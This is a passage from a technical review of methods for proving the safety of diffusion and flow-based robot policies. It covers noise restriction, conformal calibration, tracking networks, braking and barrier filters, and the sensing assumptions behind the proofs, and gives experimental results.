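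Changing the policy is simpler. If the software redraws any noise value more than 4 standard deviations from zero, it alters only about 0.4% of chunks, and a proof for the smaller box becomes a hard guarantee for the altered policy. The original diffusion sampler is harder to verify because it adds fresh noise at every pass. With ten passes, the proof must cover about 700 noise inputs per chunk instead of 70, and without redrawing, at least one value would exceed 4 standard deviations in 89% of episodes. Deterministic samplers such as DDIM use noise only at the start. Patil and colleagues describe DDIM as the standard choice in robotics, where speed matters.

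The starting noise can also be fixed at a constant value, which removes it from the verifier's inputs. Pan and colleagues set it to zero and found almost no loss in performance. Success stayed at 97% on the block task and 99% on the kitchen task, and fell from 80% to 78% on the tool task. In the obstacle example, however, zero is the worst choice, because the action stays at 0 and the robot drives straight ahead. A constant of 0.6 would work well there.

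Patil and colleagues search for a good fixed noise vector by running the policy with many candidates and keeping the one with the highest average reward. The chosen vector beat random sampling on 46 of 51 tasks when tested from new starting states, with no change to the policy's weights. On real robots, it raised success by 18% for picking up an object and by 28% for assembling a piston. Fixing the noise therefore need not reduce performance. But a proof for one vector does not cover nearby vectors, because they can lead to very different actions. The verifier must still cover every observation the robot may receive.

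*VITA* (2025) starts its flow from features of the camera image instead of noise and ends it at an encoded action. On nine simulated and five real tasks, it matched or outperformed leading policies and ran 1.9 times as fast as conventional flow matching.

### Keeping a planner to proved noise

Giacomarra, Hosseini and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Guidance for Planning with Deep Generative Models*, kept the randomness but restricted it to noise for which they had a proof. Their planners generate a whole path at once from a given starting position, and the path must satisfy a formula in signal temporal logic. The method works as follows:

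1. Draw a noise sample and improve it by gradient ascent on the formula's score.
2. Put a small box around the result and use CROWN to prove that every sample in the box gives a path that satisfies the formula.
3. Enlarge the box until the proof fails, and keep the last box that passed.
4. Repeat from other samples, then draw all future noise from these boxes only.

Inside the boxes, the noise keeps its original relative probabilities. The diffusion planners used six denoising passes with a deterministic sampler and produced paths of 15 to 17 points in the plane. The table shows the share of sampled paths that satisfied the formula. "Guided" means gradient ascent adjusted each sample but provided no proof.

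| Task | Original planner | Guided | Proved noise only |
|---|---|---|---|
| U-shaped maze | 26% | 87% | 100% |
| Left turn at a crossroads | 36% | 100% | 100% |
| Obstacle course | 9% | 56% | 100% |

The 100% in the last column is a hard guarantee for the generated path. Producing 200 valid paths took only 2 seconds, compared with an hour for guidance. But the preparation is slow. One CROWN check took about two hours for a diffusion planner and two minutes for a generative adversarial network, an older type of generator that needs only a single pass. The three-dimensional drone task was not feasible with the diffusion planner.

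The boxes also cover very little of the noise. They started at ±0.01 and grew by 0.005 at a time, so reaching ±0.05 takes nine checks, or about 18 hours. On the obstacle course, which has 30 noise numbers, a box of that size contains at most one in 10^42 of the original samples. If the boxes stayed that small, the restricted planner was close to a planner with a handful of fixed noise vectors. Each proof holds for only one starting position, so it does not provide an entry set. The robot must still follow the planned path, which the next section covers.

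*Let the Dynamics Flow* (2026) instead builds the constraint into the generator, a flow policy that outputs a velocity for the robot. Each robot state has a set of admissible velocities, and the method constrains the learned flow so that every noise sample ends inside that set. This removes the need to search over the noise, but someone has to specify admissible sets that ensure the desired behaviour.

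### A flow policy under small camera shifts

Images add thousands of inputs to the verification problem. One remedy is to describe the change in an image with very few numbers. *Testing Between the Test Cases* (2026) does this for networks that steer a car from camera images, using a single number for the strength of a disturbance. CROWN then bounds the steering command over a range of strengths. Splitting the range into more pieces helped more than a more elaborate bounding algorithm would have. With only four pieces, one bound was 1.07 times the tolerance, so that proof failed. The bounds cover only images that the chosen disturbance can produce.

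An August 2026 study, *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training*, excludes the image network from the set computation. The policy is a variant of *VITA*, so there is no noise to bound. It controls a simulated robot arm that must put a bowl in a drawer and close the drawer. The disturbance rotates one camera by up to 1 degree about each axis and moves it by up to 1 millimetre along each axis.

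Two frozen image networks turn the two camera views into 1,024 features, and a frozen linear layer compresses these to 32 numbers. The sets start at these 32 numbers, from which a small network takes a single flow step and a decoder outputs the 70 numbers of the action chunk. ReLU replaces the usual smooth activations, and batch normalisation replaces layer normalisation, so that zonotopes lose precision only at neurons whose input range includes zero. The compression was essential, because with set-based training on all 1,024 features, the best policy succeeded in only about half of its runs, and stricter width targets reduced success to zero.

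To choose the input set, they measured how much camera shifts changed the 32 numbers for held-out images. In 95% of cases, no number changed by more than about 0.240 (in standardised units), so they let each number vary by ±0.240. Set-based training then penalised the width of the action enclosure. For comparison, they continued training the same policy in three other ways: with ordinary imitation alone, with a penalty on differences between clean and shifted views, and with adversarial training, which penalises the largest action change that an attack can find inside the input set.

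The table gives results for three training runs of each kind. The radius limits how much a camera shift changes any movement command, with 99% probability. For the whole ±0.240 set, the last two columns compare the half-width of the computed enclosure with the largest change that a strong attack found.

| Training | 99% radius in each run | Median | Enclosure half-width | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
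| Imitation only | 0.231, 0.181, 0.191 | 0.191 | 321–691 | 0.62–0.76 |
| Consistent views | 0.220, 0.201, 0.186 | 0.201 | 371–693 | 0.62–0.75 |
| Adversarial | 0.173, 0.138, 0.114 | 0.138 | 171–506 | 0.26–0.45 |
| Set-based | 0.111, 0.113, 0.077 | 0.111 | 1.7–3.3 | 0.10–0.19 |

The median radius fell from 0.191 to 0.111 with set-based training, and all three of these policies still succeeded in at least 85% of runs both with and without a camera shift. The adversarial policy with radius 0.173 fell below 85% in at least one of those conditions. Set-based training also made the enclosure roughly 200 times narrower than imitation alone did.

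That enclosure is about 16 times as wide as the effect of the strongest attack. Commands in this benchmark normally lie between −1 and 1, so a half-width of 1.7 rules out very little. The ±0.240 set also does not contain every effect of a camera shift. It covered 76% to 100% of the test cases, depending on the run. A hard guarantee would need a much tighter enclosure and a proved bound on how far any permitted shift can move the 32 numbers.

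### How split conformal calibration works

The radius comes from a different calculation, split conformal calibration, which requires only running the finished policy. A case in this study is a random starting situation together with one random camera shift, and it includes 16 stored robot states. Its score S is the largest change that the shift causes in any movement command, over all 16 states and all ten steps of the chunk. Given the scores of n cases that played no part in training, sorted from smallest to largest, the radius q is the k-th score, where

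k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up. A new case then satisfies S ≤ q with probability at least 1 − α. The reason is that if the old and new cases are exchangeable, the new score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the combined ranking, and it is at most q if it takes one of the first k.

With n = 200 and α = 0.01, (n + 1)(1 − α) is 198.99, so k is 199 and q is the second-largest score. The guaranteed probability is 199/201, just over 99%. A 99% radius needs at least 99 cases, because k would exceed n with fewer. On 100 further test cases, the radius held 99 or 100 times.

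The 99% is an average over all sets of 200 cases the researchers might have drawn, so coverage for a particular set can be lower. If the scores vary continuously, there is about a 9% chance that the radius covers less than 98% of new cases. Retraining the policy also invalidates the old scores. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) examines this problem for controllers that use a calibrated error bound in their safety conditions. Changing the bound changes the controller and the states it visits, so the data used to calculate the bound no longer match those states.

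This guarantee covers changes in the commands and does not bound the robot's later states. The researchers recorded the 16 states in earlier runs with an unmoved camera, then shifted only the camera view in each one. In a real run, a changed command leads to a different state, in which the next command may change too. Even within a single chunk, ten changes of 0.111 in the same direction add up. A small radius also does not show that the original commands were safe. The guarantee does not depend on the enclosure, so the same calibration would work for a policy of any size.

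Bounding later states statistically also requires a model of the motion. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (Ma, Kantaros and colleagues, 2026) uses conformal prediction to bound the error of a model of unknown dynamics at each step. A reachability calculation then checks whether every motion within those bounds is safe. The paper tests this method on simulated tasks such as lane following and drone control.

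### Results on ten tasks

The August study repeated the comparison on ten tasks, with one training run per method. The baseline here was a policy trained on images with small random rotations and shifts. A policy met the success criterion if it completed at least 85% of 50 runs with the normal camera and at least 85% of 50 with a shifted one. The table gives both success rates, with the normal camera first.

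| Task | Baseline success | Set-based success | Baseline radius | Set-based radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soup and sauce in basket | 60%, 58% | 30%, 34% | 0.132 | 0.048 |
| Cheese and butter in basket | 42%, 52% | 44%, 42% | 0.137 | 0.083 |
| Stove on, pot on stove | 84%, 90% | 92%, 96% | 0.147 | 0.089 |
| Bowl in drawer | 98%, 100% | 94%, 92% | 0.250 | 0.293 |
| Two mugs on plates | 68%, 74% | 42%, 50% | 0.180 | 0.075 |
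| Book in caddy | 96%, 84% | 96%, 92% | 0.163 | 0.050 |
| Mug and pudding | 42%, 38% | 68%, 62% | 0.134 | 0.119 |
| Soup and cheese in basket | 78%, 66% | 48%, 62% | 0.430 | 0.084 |
| Two pots on stove | 28%, 32% | 14%, 12% | 0.086 | 0.084 |
| Mug in microwave | 78%, 74% | 60%, 62% | 0.161 | 0.053 |

Set-based training reduced the radius on nine tasks, but only three of its ten policies passed the success criterion. The baseline passed only on the bowl task, where it also had the smaller radius. The baseline missed the criterion by one run on both the stove and book tasks, so the difference between three passes and one is weak evidence of which method works better.

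The radius is informative only alongside a success rate, because a policy that did not use its camera images would have a radius of zero but would rarely complete a task. On the soup-and-sauce task, the radius fell by almost two thirds, but success with the normal camera also fell from 60% to 30%. The gains are clearest on the stove and book tasks, where the set-based policy also performed well.

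### Learned reachability values in diffusion training

Another group of methods uses reachability to train diffusion policies, without computing reachable sets. They learn the Hamilton-Jacobi value V(s) described earlier, but with the opposite sign. Here h(s) is positive when state s violates the safety limit, and V(s) ≤ 0 means that some policy can keep the robot safe starting from s. If the first action a leads to state s', its value is Q(s, a) = max{h(s), V(s')}. By induction, a robot that starts where V ≤ 0 and takes only actions with Q ≤ 0 stays safe forever.

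*Safe Score Matching* (Li, Kim and Herbert, 2026) uses this value to choose how training steers the denoising. Where V ≤ 0, training steers it towards high reward among the actions with Q ≤ 0. Elsewhere, it steers towards actions with a smaller worst violation. The theorems describe the ideal action distribution for given value functions. In practice, neural networks learn these functions from experience, so Li and colleagues test the trained policy's safety by experiment. On simulated quadrotors and a model of an F-16, the policy had the best or nearly the best task performance, and the learned value rarely marked unsafe states as safe.

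Even a perfectly trained network can be wrong about safety. To make learning stable, the method replaces the exact relation for Q with

(1 − γ)h(s) + γ max{h(s), V(s')}

for some γ slightly below 1, which gives distant violations less weight. Suppose that h is −1 until an unavoidable crash n steps ahead and +1 from then on. Solving this relation gives V = 2γ^n − 1. With γ = 0.99, V is negative for any crash at least 69 steps away, so the network would correctly learn its target and still classify a doomed state as safe.

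Li and colleagues argue that diffusion policies suit this task because the safe actions may form separate groups, and a single Gaussian would also produce unsafe actions between them. Diffusion policies can make those unsafe actions much rarer. But a continuous network with a deterministic sampler still maps some noise to unsafe actions between the groups, as in the obstacle example, so training alone cannot confine such a policy to the safe actions.

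Some methods learn the same value from recorded data alone. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model* (2024) introduced this approach for diffusion policies, and *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) is a recent successor. The learned values are only as reliable as the data.

*Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* (Simsir, Demiray and Oguz, 2026) instead learns the expected value of γ^T, where T is the number of steps until the current policy first violates the limit, and subtracts a multiple of it from the reward. This value is not a probability of failure, because with γ = 0.99, a value of 0.37 can mean either a certain violation in about 100 steps or a 37% chance of one now. The method also allows some violations by design, up to an average cost of 25 per episode. On ten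 simulated tasks, it often combined high reward with low cost, though other methods did better on two of the walking and hopping robots.

Simsir and colleagues prove that the accumulated penalty limits the future discounted cost if the learned value is exact for the current policy. They call it a learning signal and say it is not a safety certificate. A hard guarantee from any of these learned values would require verifying the value as a certificate function, using a model of the robot, and then proving that every action the diffusion policy can generate satisfies the certificate's condition.

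## Proving safety around a generative policy that is too large to verify

An engineer can prove that a robot is safe without verifying the generative policy that proposes its movements, if a small component has final control over the motors. The engineer verifies that component and assumes that any movement the policy proposes may be unsafe.

Suppose a planner gives a robot that moves along a line a list of positions to visit, with consecutive positions at most 0.5 apart. The robot moves by x' = x + u + w, where w is a disturbance with |w| ≤ 0.05. A tracking rule sets u = 0.8(p − x), where p is the next position on the list. After each step, the robot's distance from the plan is at most one fifth of the sum of its previous distance and 0.5, plus 0.05 for the disturbance. A robot that starts within 0.1875 of the plan therefore stays within 0.1875 of it. If software checks that the finished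 plan stays at least 0.19 from the wall, the robot cannot touch the wall. This holds however the plan was generated, even if it came from a diffusion model with 300 million parameters.

### Following a plan that has a proof

SaGe-MP, the method in *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners*, applies this idea to planners that generate a whole path at once:

1. Draw one path from the planner and keep it fixed.
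2. Let a small network steer the robot along it. Its inputs are the differences between the robot's state and the next few points of the path.
3. Compute reachable sets for the robot and this tracking network, for all permitted starting states and disturbances.
4. Accept the path if every set avoids the obstacles and the last one lies inside the goal region.

Step 3 doesn't include the planner, because a fixed path enters the calculation as a list of constants. The tracking network only has to correct small errors, so it needs at most 100 neurons, and in most of the tests it had two hidden layers of eight neurons each. When the researchers applied the same tools to a planner with three hidden layers of 256 neurons each, the computed sets grew without limit, although the simulated paths did not.

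Computing the sets took about 123 seconds for a planar quadcopter with six state variables and 2,153 seconds for a quadcopter with 12. Both proofs cover 100 control steps, twice as many as the longest complete proof in the 2026 ARCH-COMP competition, but their starting sets are small. The 12-variable quadcopter's initial position may vary by 0.1 metres along each axis, while its initial speed, tilt and rotation are fixed.

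The researchers also measured how often sampled paths were safe without this check.

| Planner | Paths tested | Safe without feedback | Safe with the tracking network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion, planar quadcopter | 126 | 78.5% | 94.4% |
| Flow matching, planar quadcopter | 108 | 68.5% | 81.5% |
| Vision-language model, wheeled robot | 50 | not stated | 16% |

Tracking alone helps because it corrects paths that the robot could not follow exactly. The certified rate is 100% because the robot never executes a path that fails step 4. This is a hard guarantee, whereas the percentages in the table are averages over samples.

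In another test, the planar quadcopter followed a path close to an obstacle in a million random simulations and collided seven times. At that rate, 10,000 runs would have a 93% chance of producing no collisions. The computed sets overlapped the obstacle, so the method would have rejected the path. The seven collisions confirm that the overlap was not spurious.

A single accepted path would make the robot do the same thing every time. To preserve some of the planner's variety, SaGe-MP stores several accepted paths in a library. At run time the planner proposes a new path, and the robot follows the stored path closest to it. Let p be the probability that a random path from the planner is close enough to the proposal for the resulting motions to differ by at most ε. The library then contains such a path with probability at least 1 − α after

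C ≥ ln(1/α) / p

draws from the planner. For p = 0.02 and α = 0.05, C is 150. Verifying 150 paths would take about five hours for the planar quadcopter and nearly four days for the larger one. Greater precision can be much more expensive. If the paths vary in six independent directions, halving ε divides p by about 64.

The formula assumes that draws are independent, that there is no disturbance, and that every path near the proposal would also pass the proof. It concerns only how closely the robot imitates its planner, because the safety proof for each stored path holds regardless of the library's size. In one test, the diffusion planner planned paths either above or below an obstacle, and two stored paths were enough to imitate it well.

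The planner can also be a general-purpose model. In one hardware test, Gemini 2.5 Pro planned a route for a small wheeled robot from a photograph and a written request to drive over a burger while avoiding the other food. The robot stayed inside the computed sets, although the tracking network had been trained only on paths from a different kind of planner.

### Braking along the intended path

An arm that works beside a person receives new action chunks several times a second, and nobody knows in advance how the person will move. The check therefore has to run while the robot moves. PACS, the path-consistent safety filter of Römer and colleagues, works as follows:

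1. Turn the first few actions of a chunk into waypoints, and compute the fastest trajectory through them that respects the limits on joint speed, acceleration and jerk.
2. Every millisecond, take the next short piece of this trajectory and attach a braking manoeuvre that stops the robot further along the same path.
3. Compute the space that the robot might occupy during the piece and the braking, and the space that the person might occupy in the same period.
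4. If no contact is possible while the robot is moving, execute the piece. Otherwise, execute the last braking manoeuvre that passed the check.

The robot starts at rest in a safe state and executes a piece of motion only if it has a checked way to stop afterwards. By induction, it always has a safe way to stop, so the guarantee has no time limit. *Human-Robot Gym* (2023), a collection of simulated tasks for robots and people, uses the same argument to protect people from policies that are still learning. *RAIL* (2024), an earlier filter for imitation policies, also checks that a backup plan can follow the proposed actions, but its backup may leave the policy's path.

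Suppose a gripper moves towards a hand at 0.5 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared, while the hand can move at up to 2 metres per second. Stopping takes 0.1 seconds. In that time the gripper travels 2.5 centimetres and the hand up to 20, so the gripper may continue at this speed only if the hand is at least 22.5 centimetres away, plus a margin for delays and measurement errors. At half the speed, about 11 centimetres plus the margin is enough. The filter can therefore let the arm work close to a person if the arm slows down first.

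For tasks that require contact, PACS limits the robot's kinetic energy at impact. The limits come from *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024), which distinguishes between a free body part and one that the robot could clamp against a surface. The limit for a hand is 0.265 joules if it is free and 0.014 joules if it could be clamped, and the limit near the eye is 0.001 joules. If the moving part of the robot has an effective mass of 2 kilograms, these energies correspond to speeds of about 51, 12 and 3 centimetres per second.

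A safety check took 0.20 milliseconds on average, so the filter can run 1,000 times per second. In the tests on a real arm, the policies executed six actions of 33 milliseconds from each chunk, so the filter can run about 200 checks per chunk. Each row of the table compares 30 runs without the filter to 30 runs with it. SmolVLA is a small vision-language policy that generates its actions by flow matching.

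| Task | Policy | Success, filter off | Success, filter on | Time in violation, filter off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sort blocks beside a moving hand | Diffusion | 77% | 80% | 67% |
| Take a block from a hand | Diffusion | 100% | 97% | 32% |
| Take a block from a hand | SmolVLA | 77% | 80% | 41% |
| Put a fork into a mouth | Diffusion | 63% | 63% | 85% |

With the filter on, none of the runs violated a constraint. With it off, every run did at some point. Differences of three percentage points amount to a single run, so braking had no measurable effect on task success. (For the feeding task, the researchers counted successes on a printed face with a hole for a mouth, then demonstrated the system on a person.)

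The policies probably tolerate braking so well because their inputs are camera images and joint angles, not the robot's speed. At a given point on its path, a slow robot looks the same as a fast one. If a policy also used joint speeds, a sudden stop could produce inputs unlike those in its training data.

The proof assumes bounds on the speed and acceleration of people and objects, on the delay and error in measuring them, and on how far the arm strays from its commanded trajectory. It covers only objects whose positions the system measures. PACS is designed for moving obstacles. If someone leaves a box on the robot's path, the arm stops in front of it and waits, because braking along a path cannot take the robot around the box. Römer and colleagues leave stationary obstacles to future work.

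### Barrier conditions on the plan

A filter that changes the direction of movement can go around a box. One place to make the change is inside the denoising process. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeDiffuser*, treat each point τ of a planned path as a small object that moves as denoising proceeds. Let b(τ) be positive outside the obstacle and negative inside it, and let v be the rate at which denoising moves the point. At every pass, SafeDiffuser selects the v closest to the network's own choice that satisfies

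∇b(τ)·v + c(b(τ) − γ) ≥ 0

where c is a positive constant and γ is a small margin. This is a barrier condition, but its clock is denoising time rather than physical time.

The margin is necessary because the path starts as random noise, and many of its points begin inside obstacles. The condition forces b to approach γ, and after denoising time t the remaining gap is at most e^(−ct) times its initial size. Suppose a point starts with b = −1 and ct reaches 3 by the end of denoising. Then b ends at or above γ − 0.05(γ + 1), which is nonnegative if γ is at least 0.053.

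SafeDiffuser proves that, with small enough denoising steps, every point of the finished plan lies outside the obstacle, but it doesn't prove that the robot can travel from one point to the next. If the obstacle is a metre wide, one point may lie at its left edge and the next at its right edge. Both satisfy the condition, but a robot with a tenth of a second between points would have to cross the obstacle at 10 metres per second. Xiao and colleagues call this a local trap. In a maze, all plans from the strictest version contained trapped points. Relaxing the condition in the early denoising steps reduced the share of such plans to 46%.

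Performance in the maze task changed little, with the score falling from 1.60 to between 1.52 and 1.59, depending on the version. The reward for a manipulation task rose from 0.65 to 0.93 in the strictest version. Solving an optimisation problem at each pass increased the time per pass from 0.006 to about 0.106 seconds, while a version with an explicit formula took 0.007 seconds.

*SAD-Flower* (Huang, Lederer and colleagues, 2025) adds the missing requirement that neighbouring points in a plan be consistent with a model of the robot's motion. It imposes barrier conditions on the planned commands as well as the states, and it forces the total mismatch between the plan and the model to zero by the end of the flow. The early part of the flow is left unconstrained to preserve variety. The finished plan is feasible under the model and stays within the command limits. A disturbance can still push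 the real robot away from the plan, so a proof about the moving robot also needs a controller that corrects such errors.

### Barrier conditions on the command

A filter can also enforce a barrier condition on commands just before they reach the motors. For a robot at distance d from a wall, the condition might be that its velocity is at least −2d. If the policy commands −1 at a distance of 0.1, the filter changes the command to −0.2, so the robot slows down as it approaches. This condition applies to the executed motion in physical time, and it keeps the robot safe indefinitely if the model is right, the barrier function is valid and some permitted command always satisfies the condition.

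There may be no permitted command, for example when the robot is already closer to the wall than its stopping distance, so a valid barrier function must account for that distance. In *Safe Streaming Flow Planning by Aligning Sampling Dynamics with Execution Dynamics*, Jang, Ancha and colleagues (2026) make each sampling step of a flow planner coincide with one step of physical time, so a filter has to correct only the command about to be executed, not every intermediate version of the plan. Their theorem guarantees safety if a permitted command exists at every step, but they state that they have not established this for their hand-written barriers.

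SaGe-MP tested a learned barrier function, trained only on sampled states, as a safety filter for a simulated unicycle following a generated path. The filter overrode the controller whenever a command looked unsafe, but only 46.4% of 1,000 runs from the starting set stayed safe. SaGe-MP proved that its own controller was safe from the whole set. The comparison is not evidence against barrier functions in general, because no solver had verified this one.

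### What interventions cost

A policy trained on demonstrations is reliable only in states similar to the demonstrated ones. A filter that pushes the arm aside can cause a distribution shift by leaving the arm in a position that no demonstrator visited, where the policy's next action chunk may be useless.

In the block-sorting task, the policy completed 43% of runs with a barrier filter and 80% with PACS. Recorded paths show that the barrier filter pushed the arm out of the demonstrated region and the policy had trouble recovering. In simulation with a moving ball on the table, average success over three tasks was 4% with the barrier filter and about 70% with PACS. An unfiltered controller reached 91%, but most of that gap comes from converting the policy's hand movements into the joint commands PACS needs, not from braking. The conversion alone reduced success to 70%.

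In *Intervention-Robust VLA*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) placed a fixed obstacle on a real robot arm's direct path in every run. The table shows how often two pretrained policies completed the task, whether or not they collided. Each figure comes from 20 runs.

| Task and policy | No filter | Barrier filter | Barrier filter, varied demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponge into basket, π0.5 | 30% | 5% | 65% |
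| Sponge into basket, GR00T N1.5 | 35% | 40% | 75% |
| Close drawer, π0.5 | 45% | 5% | 75% |
| Close drawer, GR00T N1.5 | 70% | 40% | 70% |

The robot collided in every run without a filter and in none with one. For the last column, the researchers replaced most of the ordinary demonstrations with an equal number that followed curved or offset paths. These taught the policy to continue from unusual positions, although none had an obstacle in the way. The policy still needed the filter. Without it, the π0.5 policy trained on the varied demonstrations collided in 20% of the sponge runs, and in half of them when the obstacles were unfamiliar.

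The two groups' results conflict less than they seem to, because the groups tested different kinds of obstacle. Römer and colleagues used a hand that moves away again, which suits a robot that waits. Huang, Chang and colleagues used an obstacle that never moved, so a filter that only brakes would have completed none of the tasks.

Another approach uses a generative policy's ability to propose many chunks for the same situation. *Certify, Then Select* (Moroncelli and Roveda, 2026) draws eight chunks, discards those that fail a barrier check, and executes the remaining one that a learned value function ranks highest. If none passes, a conventional filter or a braking manoeuvre takes over. Because the check comes before the ranking, poor ranking cannot make a certified chunk unsafe.

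They compared this with ordinary filters on simulated robots that had to obey constraints absent from training. A filter that edited a quadrotor's thrust kept it out of a no-fly zone in every episode but crashed it in 56% of them. A filter that scaled down a humanoid's joint torques to meet an effort limit made it fall in 74% of episodes. On a task with a can, correcting the finished command and correcting the plan during denoising gave almost the same results, with 37% to 61% of episodes both successful and free of violations. Selection raised this to between 70% and 89%. Most of the gain came from the learned ranking, since executing the first chunk that passed the check did no better than the filters.

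Selection fails if none of the chunks sampled from the policy passes the safety check. If 30% of the policy's chunks pass, a batch of eight has a 94% chance of containing at least one that does, but when the route ahead is blocked, the share that pass may be close to zero. A unicycle that had already committed to a blocked route stopped short of its goal in 15% of episodes. Moroncelli and Roveda reduced this to 0.4% by simulating the policy's proposals over the next eight decisions and avoiding dead ends, which made each decision 10 to 50 times slower.

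### Where the robot can stop

PACS depends on a state in which the robot can wait safely for any length of time. A table-mounted arm with its brakes on is close to ideal. A person may still walk into it, but the usual rules for collaborative robots accept this because the arm is not moving. In one of Moroncelli and Roveda's simulations, a pedestrian crossed the robot's route. In the version with a certified braking manoeuvre, all 50 contacts happened after the robot had stopped. Task success rose from 60% to 81% with two changes: executing that manoeuvre instead of an uncertified correction, and recalibrating the forecast of the pedestrian's movements.

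Other robots have no such state by default. A quadcopter has to hover, which needs its own invariant set and a charged battery, and a humanoid mid-stride has to finish the step before it can stand still. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* leaves mobile manipulators and humanoids to future work. An arm that stops while pressing a person's hand against the table can also cause harm, which is why the energy limit for clamping is much lower.

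SaGe-MP doesn't need a stop along the way, because it proves the whole path safe before the robot sets off. If the layout of obstacles changes, software can check the stored sets against the new layout in about 0.12 seconds, since the sets don't depend on the obstacles. But if an obstacle moves onto the path during execution, the robot needs an escape route that has been proved safe, and the published algorithm doesn't include one. The proof also ends at the last point of the path, where the robot needs a safe place to remain.

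### Avoiding harm and completing the task

A safety filter can keep a robot safe but prevent it from reaching its goal. Suppose a robot heads for a goal directly behind a round obstacle. The barrier filter removes the part of the command that points at the obstacle, and since the policy commanded no sideways motion, the robot stops. Ajeyemi, Jafarpour and Dall'Anese (2025), in *Neural Network-assisted Interval Reachability for Systems with Control Barrier Function-Based Safe Controllers*, point out that such standstills can be stable, so that a robot pushed slightly to one side returns to the same spot. They add that choosing a different barrier function doesn't necessarily change this. They propose computing reachable sets for the filtered robot during operation to detect a standstill in advance.

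| Design | What the proof covers | Proves arrival? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored paths with a tracking network | All states along each path, for the stated starts and disturbances | Yes | Preparation time, less variety |
| Braking along the path | No contact while moving, or contact energy below a limit | No | Waiting, possibly forever |
| Barrier during denoising | Planned points only | No | Plans that the robot may be unable to follow |
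| Barrier on the command | The moving robot, if a permitted command always exists | No | Unfamiliar states, standstills |
| Certify, then select | Each certified chunk and the braking after it | No | Dead ends |

The difference matters when skills run in sequence. A SaGe-MP proof supplies an entry set, an exit set and a time limit, which are all the entry-exit rule requires. PACS provides none of these for the task itself. It can stop the arm anywhere on its path for any length of time, so the next skill would need a proof that covers starting from all those positions. Assuming that people always move away within, say, 30 seconds would limit each wait, but whether the arm reaches its goal would still depend on the unverified policy. A sequence of such skills therefore has a hard guarantee of safety but at best a statistical guarantee of completion, based on runs with the filter switched on.

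## What the proofs assume about sensing, contact and the robot model

A hard guarantee holds only under its stated assumptions, and a small example shows how each one enters the arithmetic. Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, consider a car with a neural controller on a straight road in a crosswind. In each unit of time, the wind speed changes by at most 1, and the car moves sideways by its velocity plus the wind speed. A sensor measures the car's distance from the centre line with an error of at most 0.25. The network c receives the current reading s and the previous reading r, and outputs a change in velocity. A network verifier has to prove one property:

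|c(s, r) + 2s − r| < 1.25 for all readings between −3.25 and 3.25

Substituting this into the equations of motion cancels the position and the velocity, which leaves

next position = change in wind − 2 · current sensor error + previous sensor error + q, with |q| < 1.25

The size of the right-hand side is always below 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 1.25 = 3, so the car never leaves a road that extends 3 units to either side. With a sensor error of up to 0.3, the bound would rise to 3.15 and the proof would fail. For a robot arm that uses a camera to handle objects, such assumptions are harder to write down and check.

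### Images and certified pose estimates

A proof about a camera-based policy requires the set of images the camera could produce in each state. The robot's position determines only part of an image. The rest depends on lighting, reflections, dirt on the lens, the grain of the table and people walking past, and no equation describes all of these. Specifying a range of values for each pixel instead leaves out ordinary images and includes impossible ones. A shadow, for example, changes thousands of pixels by far more than the 1/255 that many benchmarks allow. The study of the taxiing aircraft replaced the camera with a generator network, so its results apply only to the generator's images.

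The problem becomes tractable if the camera looks at an object of known shape. Ladner, Shoukry and Althoff (2026), in *Perception with Guarantees*, compute a set that must contain the camera's true pose, meaning its position and its three angles, from one image of a flat target such as a road sign or runway marking:

1. Before operation, cut the range of possible poses into boxes. For each box, compute all pixels that the target could light up from any pose in it.
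2. When an image arrives, discard every box that could not have produced it.
3. In each remaining box, use the corners of the target in the image to cut away poses that would put those corners elsewhere.

In a simulated landing with the runway number "30" as the target, the first step took 1.9 hours. The second reduced 5,979 boxes to 42 on average, and the third left 0.16% of the original pose volume. On 138 real images of a sign for slow-moving vehicles, the method left 5.5% of the volume, or 1.2% after simple denoising. The computed set contained the true pose in all 138 real images and all 100 simulated ones. Each image took two to three seconds.

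A small share of a six-dimensional volume can still span a wide range in each dimension. If all six ranges shrank equally, 1.2% of the volume would leave 48% of each range, or about half a metre along each position axis in the sign experiment. The guarantee also assumes that the target is in clear view, that noise changes at most 1% of the pixels, and that noise never erases the target's edges. Ladner and colleagues chose the 1% limit from their recordings. If a hand covers a corner of the sign, the method can discard the true pose.

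*Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models* (2026) uses a similar model of image formation to train a neural pose estimator with a certified error bound, and adds a certified object detector for cluttered scenes. On real images of a traffic sign, the estimator's errors stayed within the bound. Both methods were tested on flat objects of known shape, so the tests don't cover objects such as a crumpled towel or an unfamiliar mug.

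A proof can treat a bounded sensor error as another disturbance. If the position reading skill A receives is off by up to e, the skill's command changes by up to 0.5e. The five-step handover to skill B, whose entry set is [0.9, 1.25], tolerates an error of at most 0.02. With an error of 0.1, the robot can stop at 1.29, outside that set.

### When the sensor model is wrong

In *Case Study*, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019) ran verified controllers on a real robot whose sensor sometimes violated the proofs' assumptions. They trained 12 small networks to steer a model racing car around a corner in a corridor, using 21 LiDAR distances as input. For seven networks, a verifier proved that the car stays at least 0.3 metres from the walls for seven seconds, from any start in a range 20 centimetres wide. For the other five, the verifier ran out of time or crashed.

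The proofs assume that each beam returns the distance to the first wall it hits. A reflective surface can deflect the beam, and the sensor then reports no obstacle in that direction. The researchers drove each network ten times with most reflective surfaces covered and ten times with them exposed. A run counted as safe if the car did not hit a wall.

| Controllers | Safe runs, surfaces covered | Safe runs, surfaces exposed |
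|---|---|---|
| Seven with a proof | 64 of 70 | 47 of 70 |
| Five without a proof | 45 of 50 | 29 of 50 |

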